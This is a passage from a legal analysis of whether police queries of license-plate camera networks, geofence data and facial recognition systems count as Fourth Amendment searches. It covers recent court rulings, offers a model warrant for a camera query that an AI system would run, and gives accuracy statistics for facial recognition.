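The judge in a California case, *United States v. Riley*, relied more on how little data police had obtained. Kerr described the ruling in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) as the first on Flock cameras after *Chatrie* that he knew of. Police investigating two kidnappings had queried the cameras of Culver City and Carson and received four photographs from each city. The judge found no search, because eight photographs did not give a detailed log of the defendant's movements or show whom he associated with. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*, in which Kagan refused to let the result depend on how much police obtained. The judge also found that police could not have reconstructed the defendant's complete routes, even with other information, and this part of the ruling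 is easier to defend.

On 1 October 2026 Judge Sara Hill, a federal trial judge in Oklahoma, reached the opposite conclusion. A Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, had seen Melisa Kyle's car change lanes without signalling. Because it had a California plate, he looked it up in Flock's national database and learned that it had travelled widely over the previous month. He stopped Kyle, ran more queries and questioned her about where she had been. He then searched the car, largely because of what the database had shown him, and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

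Hill excluded the drugs. Smalley reports that the deputy had quickly obtained about 50 sightings of Kyle's car in several states, without probable cause. Hill accepted that the cameras reveal less than a phone does, but considered them unconstitutional because police can passively record everyone's whereabouts over a long period and then use the information for any purpose they like. She also rejected the argument that drivers are in public view, since people carry phones in public view too.

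Her ruling is narrower than some of its language suggests. It concerned a month of travel that a deputy looked up for hardly any reason, and it requires a warrant for only some plate queries. Checking whether a passing car is stolen is quite different from looking up a month of travel. The ruling does not bind other judges, and Flock said it expected a higher court to overturn it.

In November a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex asked Judge Bill Lewis, in Alabama, to follow Hill, but Lewis refused. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) quotes Lewis's view that each record is only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment on a public road. Lewis also relied on the statement in *Knotts* that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. Hill had warned that the cameras could multiply until they resembled a fleet of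 drones watching every vehicle in a city. Lewis answered that he had to decide on present facts and could not speculate about what Flock might be able to do later.

Davis and other judges have taken the same approach to future technology, but it fits awkwardly with Supreme Court precedent. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), where agents had aimed a thermal imager at a house, the Court said its rule had to take account of more advanced systems already in use or in development. It repeated this in *Carpenter*, where phone records were becoming more precise. A judge therefore has good reason to consider cameras a city has ordered or software already on sale, though not every device that someone might invent.

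### The cases before the appeals courts

In a case before the Seventh Circuit, two drivers want to stop the Illinois State Police from photographing plates on expressways with plate readers and from using a national database to retrieve the pictures. In 2025 a trial judge ruled, as Davis later did, that such plaintiffs could challenge the photographing but not the database queries. The judge held that using the cameras was not a search, because a GPS tracker follows a car everywhere, while these cameras record only which parts of an expressway it uses. Bilyk (2026), in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*, reported in September that the appeals court was about to consider the case.

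This case may be harder to win than the Norfolk appeal. The Massachusetts court pointed out that an expressway camera reveals less about someone's life than one at a junction near a clinic, and the Seventh Circuit has already allowed 18 months of filming outside a home. But *Chatrie* makes it easier to argue that the judges should consider everything in the national database.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for police in *United States v. Porter* (2026), shortly before *Chatrie*. An officer in the small city of Gautier, Mississippi, received an alert that a plate reader had detected a car linked to a man wanted for aggravated assault. The system had detected the car earlier that day and the day before, but the officer had failed to find it in heavy traffic. The judges took this as evidence of the system's limits. Gautier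 had no more than ten cameras, and the judges thought the system was closer to the beeper in *Knotts* than to phone records.

*Chatrie* might not change that court's view, because the court had already ruled in 2024 that police conduct a search when they obtain Google's location data, and it cited that ruling in *Porter* to explain why plate readers were different. Porter's lawyers took the case to the Supreme Court in July. The Fifth Circuit heard another plate reader case in October, Kerr said in a lecture published as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*. The Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind Lewis, heard one in July and had not ruled by mid-September. Jones and Freemon (2026) report in *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights* that a man convicted in connection with five armed robberies in North Texas appealed on this ground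 in October.

Commentators disagree about which way the courts are moving. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, thinks recent federal and state decisions indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) describes the challenges as unlikely to succeed. Federal decisions so far fit Reason's view better. As late as January, Davis wrote that courts had "almost uniformly" upheld the cameras, and Hill's decision is the main exception since then.

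### Counting the location points

Judges often compare camera networks with phone records by counting how many times a day each one locates a person. Google recorded a phone about every two minutes, or 720 times a day. The planes over Baltimore could have photographed someone 43,200 times in a day, but only if that person stayed outdoors for all twelve hours of recording, which almost nobody does.

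| Case | What recorded people | Locations per person per day | What police obtained or kept | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beautiful Struggle* | Planes | Up to 43,200 | 45 days of pictures | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | Google's phone records | About 720 | Two hours, or about 60 locations | Yes |
| *Carpenter* | Cell sites | About 101 | 12,898 locations over about four months | Yes |
| *Schmidt* | 176 plate readers | About 3.5 and 2.4 | 21 days, or about 73 and 50 locations | No |
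| Kyle's case, Oklahoma | National plate database | About 1.7 | A month, or about 50 locations | Yes |
| *Riley* | Plate readers in two cities | Not comparable | Eight photographs | No |

The daily rates clearly separate phones and planes from plate readers, but they do not explain why Hill and Davis disagreed. The database located Kyle's car only about half as often as Norfolk's cameras located Schmidt's, and the total police obtained on Kyle was close to the total Norfolk keeps on Arrington. The judges disagreed mainly because they applied different law and the records covered different areas. Kyle's records covered several states, and a deputy had looked them up, while nobody had looked up the Norfolk residents' records.

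Fifty sightings a month is not unusual either, since Flock's cameras read the average American vehicle more than 60 times. Some agencies do not share their reads, so no single officer can see all of them. Even so, a rule that treats fifty sightings as a search would cover queries about many ordinary drivers.

Daily averages also make plate readers look less intrusive than they are, because a car spends most of the day parked, when it passes no cameras. If Schmidt drives for an hour a day, the cameras would locate him about 3.5 times during that hour, while the phone records located Timothy Carpenter about 4.2 times in an average hour. Each camera sighting is also far more precise than a cell site record.

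The comparison still favours Norfolk in one respect. Carpenter's phone kept generating location records when he stopped, so police could learn roughly where he slept and how long he stayed somewhere. Norfolk's cameras give police a few exact locations along a drive but nothing after the car stops. Ten records of someone sitting in a clinic reveal more than ten of the same person driving past it, so the number of points per day cannot by itself determine whether tracking is a search.

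### Data retrieved, data held or what the system can do

A court that counts the data police actually retrieved will usually rule for them. In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), a case about a series of robberies, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" but let prosecutors use the evidence. His list of earlier cases, reproduced in a legal blog's post *N.D.Ohio*, shows how little police usually retrieved: two images in one case, five or six results in another and about two dozen over ten weeks in a third. Only one of the other cases he compared involved a long record of a suspect's travels, with 106 results from 33 places in four and a half months. The Techdirt headline *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* describes the usual outcome.

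Under this test, the police win *Riley* easily and Kyle has a good argument. Chatrie would have received less protection than the Supreme Court gave him, since police took only about 60 locations from his phone. The test also barely addresses the other people whose records a query returns. One Flock query in a Richmond case produced 2,500 results, the most the system would show. If a court counts only the sightings of the defendant, an officer could examine thousands of photographs of strangers without it counting as a search of anyone.

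If courts counted the data that police hold, how soon police delete it would matter more. Norfolk keeps locations for 21 days, so it has about 73 for Schmidt at any time. If it kept them for three years, the retention period in the lawsuit against Marco Island, the same cameras would give it about 3,800. That would reveal far more about a person's habits, even though the gaps between the cameras would be just as large. But the amount of data varies widely between drivers. A typical Norfolk vehicle appears once every two days, which makes about ten records in 21 days. Under a strict count, a query about Schmidt might need a warrant while the same query about a neighbour who mostly works from home would not, and an officer could not tell in advance which query needed one.

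Davis avoided this by asking what the whole system could reveal, and the Supreme Court judged Google's database in much the same way. Of the three approaches, this one fits *Chatrie* best, because police cannot avoid it by making a small request. In principle, it also lets a department work out its legal position before anyone runs a query.

The result then depends on which cameras count as part of the system. Norfolk's network has 176 cameras if a judge counts only the city's own, and 219 if privately owned ones are included. Alaniz could query a national database. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras at once, according to Sanders. The sensible measure is the number of cameras the officer can query. For a search like the one in Texas, it makes little sense to count only the cameras in the officer's own county, which is roughly what judges do when they point to ten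 cameras in Gautier. Measured by what officers can query, Virginia's limit on sharing data outside the state gives its cities a much better defence than Tulsa County had.

Kerr doubts that any such threshold would work. In the Stanford lecture he says that police will stay just under the limit if the rule depends on how many cameras a town has. He expects judges to divide sharply between his two fixed rules, under which a plate reader query is always a search or never one. Either rule would give officers a clear answer. But if every query is a search, police would need a warrant or an emergency to look for a single sighting of a getaway car, and if none is, they could follow everyone in a city with cameras on every block.

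### What denser cameras or face matching would change

Norfolk would need about 29 times as many cameras, or roughly 5,100, to locate Schmidt 101 times a day, the rate in the *Carpenter* phone records. This assumes that sightings increase in proportion to the number of cameras. The true number would be higher, because the police have already put cameras in the best positions.

Chicago police have access to more than 32,000 linked cameras in a city of about 234 square miles, or around 137 per square mile. Norfolk has fewer than three plate readers per square mile. At Chicago's density, Norfolk would have about 9,000 cameras. Most of Chicago's are ordinary video cameras, so they do not all read plates, and some point at places where few cars pass. But with software that could pick out the same vehicle across the cameras, the city could come much closer to Davis's example of a camera on every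 block without installing anything on the street.

Face matching would remove another of the differences that Davis relied on. A plate reader loses a driver who parks and walks away, and it cannot show who was driving. Retrospective facial recognition across street cameras could track that person on foot and identify them. Someone who walks for an hour through a city centre with a camera every hundred metres would pass about 50 cameras. Even if poor angles and bad light let the software recognise only one view in three, police would have about 16 locations for that hour, roughly four times the hourly rate in *Carpenter*.

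The three tests would treat such software differently. Adding face matching to a city's stored video does not add recordings, so a court that measured only the volume of data would see no change. A court that counted what police retrieved would find a search only once a query returned a long track. Under Davis's approach, the system could become a search as soon as the software was switched on, because police could then turn thousands of separate recordings into a record of one person's movements.

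## When a machine search begins, and what a warrant for an AI query would have to say

Judge Davis asked what a camera system could reveal, but courts could also ask when a search begins. It could begin when a camera records the street, when software labels a truck as red, when an officer types a query, or when someone looks at the results. The choice matters because police need a warrant before the search starts. If recording is the search, no warrant could cover it, since nobody has probable cause to suspect everyone on a street. If the search begins only when someone looks at the results, software could study everyone for years before police needed a warrant.

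### Whether a search needs a human observer

In a 2005 article about police searches of computers, Orin Kerr argued that a search happens when information is "exposed to possible human observation", for example on a screen, not when a machine copies or processes it. This rule suited computer searches because police who seize a computer usually copy the whole hard drive and sort through it later, and the law has to control which files they open.

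Zittrain (2006), in *Searches and Seizures in a Networked World*, replied that the same rule would be dangerous if the government could copy everyone's data. Police normally have to enter a home or make a company cooperate, and either step gives a judge or the public a chance to object. Once the government holds the data, only its own restraint limits what it looks at. Kerr himself had called this prospect "downright creepy". He later argued that copying can be a seizure if it interrupts the possession or transmission of data, according to an abstract that the blogger Dissent (2010) republished. That argument does little to protect someone filmed by a street camera, because filming doesn't interrupt the person's possession or transmission of data.

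Opponents of mass scanning go further and argue that scanning everyone to find one person is a search of everyone. The Cato Institute (2016) used the word "pre-search" for recording a whole city so that police can later find whatever they decide to look for, and for motor vehicle departments running facial recognition on every licence holder. Okello Chatrie's comparison with safe deposit boxes is based on the same idea.

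Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, argues that the size of a search depends on the filter, meaning what the query is set to look for, and not on how many records the software scans. He compares a filter that finds no match to a key that doesn't fit a lock, because whoever tries the key never sees what is behind the door. When Google looked for phones near the credit union, police learned only that the other phones were somewhere else.

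He is right about most of the records in a typical scan. An officer who searches for red pickups learns nothing useful about a blue hatchback. But sometimes an empty result is revealing. An officer who searches for a pastor's car outside a political meeting and finds nothing learns that the pastor probably stayed away. Kerr's test can deal with this, because it counts what can be inferred from a result as well as what the result shows directly. Matthew Tokson, who reviewed Kerr's book on digital searches for Lawfare, thinks Kerr relies too much on physical analogies and so gives online data too little protection. The key analogy has that weakness, because nobody can try a key in a million doors in a second.

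### Drug dogs and stolen cars

An Illinois state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding. While the trooper wrote the ticket, another walked a drug-detection dog around the car. The dog reacted at the trunk, the troopers found marijuana there, and Caballes received a 12-year prison sentence. In *Illinois v. Caballes*, the Supreme Court (2005) held that the dog's sniff was not a search, because it could reveal only an illegal substance and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing one. The Court distinguished the thermal imager in *Kyllo*, which could also detect lawful activity inside a house.

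Justice Brennan worried about this reasoning in a 1984 dissent. He imagined police driving through a neighbourhood with a device that could instantly detect cocaine, and pointing it at every home. In *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), the law professor Jane Bambauer argues that software is getting close to such a device. She defines a "filtered dragnet" as a search that starts from a crime rather than a suspect, reveals nothing to police until it has found probable cause, and withholds irrelevant details. She thinks it could protect privacy better than ordinary detective work, which often exposes innocent people to suspicion. But she worries that because American law punishes so many minor acts, near-perfect detection would let police arrest almost anyone. She therefore wants courts to require even-handed use and allow arrests only for serious wrongdoing.

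Checking passing plates against a list of stolen cars is most like using a drug-sniffing dog, because a correct alert reveals a car that the driver probably has no right to. A search for a red pickup with a ladder is different, because nearly all the drivers it finds have done nothing wrong. Bambauer counts facial recognition from crime footage among her examples, but software that always returns ten candidates, however poor the matches, does not meet her definition.

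Dogs also make mistakes. Justice Souter dissented in *Caballes* partly because dogs gave false alerts 12.5 to 60 percent of the time in tests he cited. A false alert exposes an innocent driver's trunk to a search, so the claim that a sniff reveals only contraband depends on how often the dog is right.

### Matched files and the person who opens them

Email companies already use software to scan huge numbers of private files for child abuse images. The software converts each file into a hash, a short string of characters that a different file is very unlikely to share, and compares that hash with the hashes of known images. The company must report any child abuse images it finds, and courts have had to decide whether an investigator may then open the reported files without a warrant.

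In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. An analyst at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of such matches, opened the email and all four attachments. A federal appeals court held that the centre was acting for the government and had conducted a search, because opening the email could reveal much more than AOL's match had. In *Wilson* (Berzon, 2021), no Google employee had looked at the matched files, and the appeals court vacated the conviction.

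The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed in 2024 in Ryan Maher's case. Police learned "exactly what was depicted" by opening his file, whereas they had known from Google's software only that the hash matched. The court thought the match might well have given them probable cause for a warrant, but they had not applied for one before looking. Maher still lost his appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reported.

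The distinction can apply within a single report. In *United States v. Lowers*, Google reported 156 images. One of its employees had just looked at 31 of them, and software alone had matched the other 125.

None of these cases shows that the automated scan is itself a search under the Fourth Amendment. Google scanned the files as a private company, so the amendment did not apply to that step. But the cases support treating a person's viewing of a file as a separate intrusion, even after software has correctly identified it. For cameras, that suggests letting software find possible matches but requiring an officer to get a warrant before opening them. The comparison is imperfect because a truck on a public road is not private in the way an unopened email attachment is.

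A hash match is also far more reliable than a label such as "red pickup". But the D.C. Circuit (2026) described a Google file-matching tool that can flag files that are not identical to known images, sometimes with no human review before the report goes out. A looser match gives less certainty about what a file contains until a person looks at it.

### When an AI agent reports only its conclusions

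Suppose a detective asks an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task in several steps, who was watching a shop in the week before a robbery. The agent follows a dozen people from camera to camera and reports that one man probably was watching the shop. Although the detective hasn't seen any of the footage, the answer is a search of that man under Kerr's 2005 definition, which covers information "from or about" the data. It is less clear whether police have also searched the eleven people the agent followed and ruled out.

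A Harvard Law Review note, *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), describes a similar hypothetical. An algorithm flags someone who has bought fertilizer and a large truck and emailed a Lebanese address. A government official then goes through the person's bank records, purchases and contacts, and finds only that a farmer was asking an uncle for advice. Today an AI agent could read those records instead and report that the farmer was harmless. The official would learn very little, but the software would have made the same decisions to search further that the official makes in the note.

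Kerr defends scanning on the ground that "a digital filter is dumb". A plate search fits that description because it applies one test fixed in advance, but an AI agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found. Security Boulevard's *Geofence Warrants and Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI interprets context and infers intent, which a drug dog does not. If an agent is told to report anything suspicious, a judge has hardly any filter setting to assess. The judge could still control such a search by specifying which footage the agent may open and which question it may answer, and by requiring a log of every step. Without those limits, the agent has the "roving commission" that Justice Jackson objected to giving officers.

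The law should treat a search as beginning with the query, because the officer then knows what the software will look for and in which footage, so a judge has something definite to approve. This also fits the Supreme Court's statement in *Chatrie* that a search is "good or bad when it starts". If the search began only when a person looked at the results, an AI agent could finish all its work before any rule applied. Labelling trucks by colour before a query does little harm until someone uses the labels, but making a face template of every passer-by is more serious because each template can identify someone. A rule about queries would also leave police with the stored recordings that Zittrain worried about, so legislatures would still need to limit how long police can keep them.

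### General warrants and reverse searches

In 1763, British officials used a general warrant to look for the people behind an issue of the newspaper *The North Briton*. The warrant named no suspects, so the officials decided whose homes to enter, and they arrested dozens of people. Such cases inspired the Fourth Amendment's particularity requirement. A reverse search also begins without a named suspect. The Liberty Justice Center (2026) argued in *Chatrie* that geofence warrants turn innocent bystanders into targets. Ferguson (2024) wants courts to give more weight to the principle against rummaging when they assess digital searches.

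The Fifth Circuit accepted the strongest version of this objection in *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about the robbery of a mail carrier in Mississippi, and held that geofence warrants are general warrants. Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer one, and the warrants "never include a specific user to be identified". The court still allowed the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith.

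The Fifth Circuit, which decided *Smith*, also ruled in *Porter* that police had not needed a warrant for a plate reader alert. If the Supreme Court held that querying a camera database is a search, police in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi could go from needing no warrant to being unable to get a valid one, unless the Fifth Circuit abandoned its reasoning in *Smith*.

Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, answers the Fifth Circuit well. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court let police use a warrant to search a student newspaper's office for photographs that might identify protesters. The police didn't know the protesters' names, and a warrant to find an unknown face in stored footage would serve much the same purpose. Kerr also points out that the Court has repeatedly refused to hold that no warrant could authorize a new kind of surveillance.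 In *United States v. Karo* (1984), it said that a warrant for a beeper could describe the object it would be placed in, the reasons for using it and how long the tracking would last, even though nobody knew where the object would go.

Chatrie's lawyers also argued that police needed probable cause for each phone inside the circle. They relied on *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), in which officers with a warrant for a tavern searched its customers. Kerr replies that *Ybarra* concerned searches of people's bodies, and that learning which phones were nearby is more like walking into the tavern and seeing who is there. That is a fair answer for the first list of results, but it would not justify stopping every driver on the list.

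Other courts have accepted reverse searches with conditions. In *Commonwealth v. Perry* (2022), Massachusetts police investigating a series of robberies and a killing obtained "tower dumps", records of every phone that connected to particular cell towers. The records covered more than 50,000 people. The state's highest court upheld one of the two warrants and rejected the other. It ruled that in future only a judge could approve a tower dump, and that the warrant must provide for disposing of irrelevant data. In 2021, a federal magistrate judge in Washington, D.C., approved a geofence warrant on the condition that investigators return to court before Google identified anyone. But in 2025 a federal judge in Nevada called a tower dump a general warrant, though the judge admitted the evidence.

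Police use keyword warrants to find out from a search engine company who searched for a particular phrase. After arsonists killed five people in a Denver house in 2020, police asked Google who had recently searched for its address. *Big Data Searches and the Future of Criminal Procedure* reports that the results led to three suspects, who had attacked the wrong house because of a misleading phone-location signal. In 2023, Colorado's highest court let prosecutors use the evidence, but only because police had acted in good faith. It assumed, without deciding, that the warrant lacked probable cause for each user.

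The most precise reverse warrant on record may be one for ChatGPT. In 2025 federal investigators knew that an unidentified suspect in a child exploitation case had asked the chatbot what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. They obtained a warrant that described the user by that prompt and the chatbot's answer, the Congressional Research Service reports. Very few people could have matched both. A red pickup with a ladder is much less distinctive, so a warrant to search for one needs precise limits on place and time.

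### A warrant for a red pickup

Suppose a man shoots a shopkeeper at about half past two, and a witness sees him drive off in a red pickup with a ladder in the back. Police want to search stored footage for "red pickup with a ladder, within 500 metres, 2 to 3 pm".

Probable cause is not hard to show, because the officer has a witness, a serious crime, and a list of cameras on the roads leading away from the shop.

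The particularity requirement is harder to meet. A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about eleven times the area of the *Chatrie* circle, but that is reasonable for a vehicle, which can drive 500 metres in under a minute. The one-hour window is harder to justify. If the witness is sure of the time, the 15 minutes from 2:25 to 2:40 would probably be enough and would cut the number of vehicles by about three-quarters. Police might want the full hour if they had reason to think the gunman had waited nearby.

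A warrant for this query could set these terms:

1. Officers may query only the cameras on an attached list, all of them on public roads within 500 metres of the shop.
2. They may query only footage from 2 to 3 pm on the day of the shooting, and they must run the query within ten days.
3. They may search for a red pickup carrying a ladder. They may reword this, for example to "maroon truck", but may not search for a driver's race, a bumper sticker or any other new feature.
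4. If the query finds more than 50 vehicles, the software shows only the number, and the officers must ask the judge for a narrower search.
5. The software blurs plates and faces. An officer checks each image against the witness's description and records why it stays on the list or comes off.
6. Officers may not uncover a plate, look up an owner or follow a truck to other cameras until a judge has approved that step for that truck.
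7. Police seal the rejected images, use them for nothing else, and delete them when the case ends.
8. The system logs every query and every image that anyone opens, and the judge receives the log.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 6,000 vehicles pass the listed cameras in the hour and four of them are red pickups with ladders. If the software finds all four but also wrongly flags one in every 200 of the other vehicles, it returns 34 images, and the officer can discard the 30 mistakes by looking at them. Suppose also that two of the four trucks passed before the shooting and a third was driving towards the shop ten minutes after it. The officer then has good reason to ask the judge for the fourth truck's plate. If nothing distinguished the four trucks, a one-in-four chance might still justify revealing the registered owners, which is a modest intrusion, but it would not justify following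 all four trucks for the rest of the week.

Sealing is better than immediate deletion because evidence of the other three trucks might help the defence. If prosecutors charge one driver, that driver's lawyer will want to know that three similar trucks were nearby.

Kerr would object to part of this design. He doubts that the Constitution allows warrants with several stages, because judges normally approve a search and leave officers to decide how to carry it out. He would prefer that police get all the data at once and face strict limits on using whatever turns out to be irrelevant. He also thinks the last step in *Chatrie*, when Google handed over names, was not a search. Police could avoid the problem with several-stage warrants by applying for two separate ones. A legislature could require a judge's approval before police identify anyone, whether or not the Fourth Amendment requires it.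 A model state law from a University of Colorado legal clinic, described by Lopez, would also limit geofence searches to serious crimes for which other methods had failed or were not feasible.

The blurring depends on the software, so a city would have to require the feature when it bought the system. A police force that owns its database could also remove the blur without permission, so someone outside the force should be able to read the log.

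### The same request for a face, or for live tracking

If the shop's camera recorded the gunman's face, police could ask for anyone matching it within the same 500 metres and hour. If they already knew which truck they wanted, they could ask to follow it from then on. The warrant's terms would have to change in both cases.

| | Red pickup in stored footage | Face in stored footage | Live tracking of a known truck |
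|---|---|---|---|
| What police know | A description, a place and a time | A picture, a place and a time | The truck, but not where it will go |
| What the software examines | Vehicles that passed in one hour | Every visible face from that hour | Every vehicle passing the cameras until the order ends |
| Likely result | Several trucks, most of them irrelevant | One person, possibly the wrong one | A growing record of one truck's journeys |
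| Most important limits | Time and number of results | Picture quality and match threshold | End date and places excluded |
| Next return to the judge | Before police see a plate | Before police attach a name | Before any extension |

The face query is narrower than the vehicle query when the software is right, but a wrong match does more harm. Officers can easily tell a blue van from a red pickup, whereas people are poor at telling similar strangers apart, so human review catches fewer errors in face matches. The warrant should therefore set a minimum picture quality and require evidence other than the match before an arrest.

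Finding the man in footage also doesn't reveal his name. To learn it, police would compare his picture with licence or custody photographs. Limits on place and time don't apply to that kind of search, so a judge can only specify which database police may use and how many candidates they may see.

Live tracking poses the opposite problem, because the target is specific but nobody can say in advance where the truck will go or what the cameras will show. Wiretap law offers the best model. *Berger v. New York* required eavesdropping to stop once police had what they were looking for, and required fresh probable cause for any extension. Federal rules already limit a warrant for a tracking device to 45 days at a time. A camera order could adopt the same limits and end as soon as police find the truck. It could also exclude cameras inside places such as hospitals.

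If police want to look for the gunman's face in live video, the software has to scan every pedestrian until he appears, which could take weeks. A judge might reasonably allow this for an afternoon at one station where police expect him, but refuse it for a whole city.

### Model error, delay and lower thresholds

A magistrate cannot inspect a neural network to learn how often it mistakes a roof rack for a ladder, but could judge its reliability from test results. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court let judges rely on a drug-detection dog's performance in controlled tests, provided that defendants could challenge that evidence. An application for a camera query could similarly name the software and its version, give its error rates on comparable footage, and disclose any known weakness.

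This works well for faces and plates, which researchers can test in large numbers, but less well for typed searches, because nobody can test every phrase an officer might invent. Returning to the judge helps, because if 30 of the 34 images turned out to be wrong, the judge learns how badly the software handled this phrase before deciding whether to reveal a plate. The judge still won't know whether the software missed the gunman's truck, so the application should not present the remaining trucks as a complete list.

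Judges also need to know that police used software. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's book, discusses the case of Randal Reid, in which a judge signed a warrant without knowing that the match came from facial recognition. Even an expert judge could not have questioned a match that the application concealed.

The objection about delay is strongest in the first hour after a crime. If the gunman has just driven off and may shoot someone else, police can search immediately under the emergency exception. A statute could then require them to apply to a judge within 24 hours, as Montana does for face searches. If the danger has passed but the system will soon erase the footage, police can copy and lock it without looking at it while they apply for a warrant. In most other cases, a short wait does little harm. The judges in the Utah study usually needed only minutes to review an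 application, although writing one takes longer.

Some cases fall between those two, such as when a detective has only a vague tip and there is no emergency. Reasonable suspicion could be enough for a first query that covers a short period and returns only a count or blurred images. Police would need probable cause to reveal license plates, attach names or track anyone further. Chief Justice Gants proposed a similar division for license plate readers in Massachusetts.

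The lower threshold has a constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment forbids warrants without probable cause, and *Carpenter* rejected a lower standard for phone records. The threshold would be constitutional only if courts held that the blurred first query was not a search, or was a search that is reasonable without a warrant. The argument for such a holding is quite good, because knowing that four unidentified red pickups passed a shop tells an officer almost nothing about anyone. The argument would be much weaker if the first query followed even one of those trucks home.

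## How often these systems err, are misused or solve crimes, and what a warrant would change

Supporters of requiring warrants for camera searches often point to innocent drivers whom police held at gunpoint and to officers who tracked former partners. A warrant requirement would have prevented few of the armed stops, because most did not begin with a query about someone's past movements. It could have prevented much of the tracking, but only if the software had blocked queries made without a warrant.

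### Laboratory tests of facial recognition

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software that British police were using to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, took pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and among Asian, Black and White people. The database held another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and none in 3,914.

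The software listed the right person first in all but three searches when that person was in the database. When it searched for someone who wasn't, any candidate it returned was wrong, and the number of errors depended on the match threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it returned a wrong candidate in 0.04 percent of these searches for White people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men.

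At 0.9, it returned no wrong candidates, but it missed more of the people who were in the database. It found 98 percent of Asian volunteers, 91 percent of White volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers.

Real searches are harder than those in the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many stills from shop cameras. The police database also holds about 19 million images, more than a hundred times as many as the test used, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In response to the findings, the Home Office said that a trained operator and an investigator check every possible match, and that police must look for other evidence before acting on one. It had also bought replacement software.

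The laboratory tested the replacement in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) and found a range of thresholds at which the software made no mistakes with any group. Outside that range, accuracy differed between groups. At one very strict threshold, the software found 95.3 percent of Black men but 90.2 percent of Black women.

Better software therefore helps only if police choose the right setting, and they have reasons to choose a looser one. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained that a measure against bias in the older system produced fewer potential suspects, and got the measure overturned. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee most English and Welsh forces, said police had used the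 technology "without adequate safeguards".

Live systems show the same pattern. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the laboratory tested the software London's police use and found no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 or above, but more false matches for Black people than for others at 0.58 and 0.56. The laboratory also tested a rival product, Corsight, at three operational settings and found no statistically significant differences between groups at the two stricter ones, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*.

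In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software from many suppliers. Its 2019 study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, and NIST says it was the first to compare demographic groups in one-to-many searches. That study is now old, and slides by Grother, who runs the tests, show large gains in accuracy up to 2026. Grother also warns about agencies that keep using outdated algorithms. The summary table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, updated in March 2025, compares errors by age, sex and race, but only for one-to-one checks such as unlocking a phone, so it is little help in estimating how often a police database search would point to the wrong person.

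### How many alerts are right

Even accurate software can produce mostly wrong alerts if few of the people scanned are wanted by police. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 people and the software raises a false alert for one innocent person in 10,000. Two of those people are wanted, and the software has a 90 percent chance of recognising each. On average it would produce 5 false alerts and 1.8 true ones, so only about 26 percent of its alerts would be right.

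London's results are far better. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment of live facial recognition. In January 2026 the force used it 21 times, scanned about 307,000 faces and got 200 alerts. Officers confirmed that two were false, and they made 112 arrests. In eight deployments for a large event in west London in late August, one of 221 alerts was false.

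About 99 percent of the January alerts were therefore correct. This share was higher than in the example for two reasons. The false alert rate was about one in 153,000, roughly 15 times lower than in the example. The watchlists also held about 17,000 people, and the cameras recognised roughly 32 of them for every 50,000 faces, compared with 1.8 in the example. Changing either of these two rates in the example to London's would raise its share of correct alerts to about 85 percent. A long watchlist also creates more chances for a false match, which makes the low false alert rate more impressive.

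The log does not show how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. It does show that 65 of the 200 alerts led to no action, although nearly all of those 65 were correct, so a correct match is often no reason for an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) complained that, in the previous year's figures, most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest.

In the year to September 2025 the force scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. It arrested nobody because of a false alert, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant, but the second claim is doubtful. If the software erred equally often with everyone and half of the people scanned were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts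 would involve Black people only about 5 percent of the time, and even less often if fewer than half were Black. The software may not be the only cause, because a watchlist with many Black people on it creates more chances to mistake a Black passer-by for one of them.

### Wrongful arrests and armed stops

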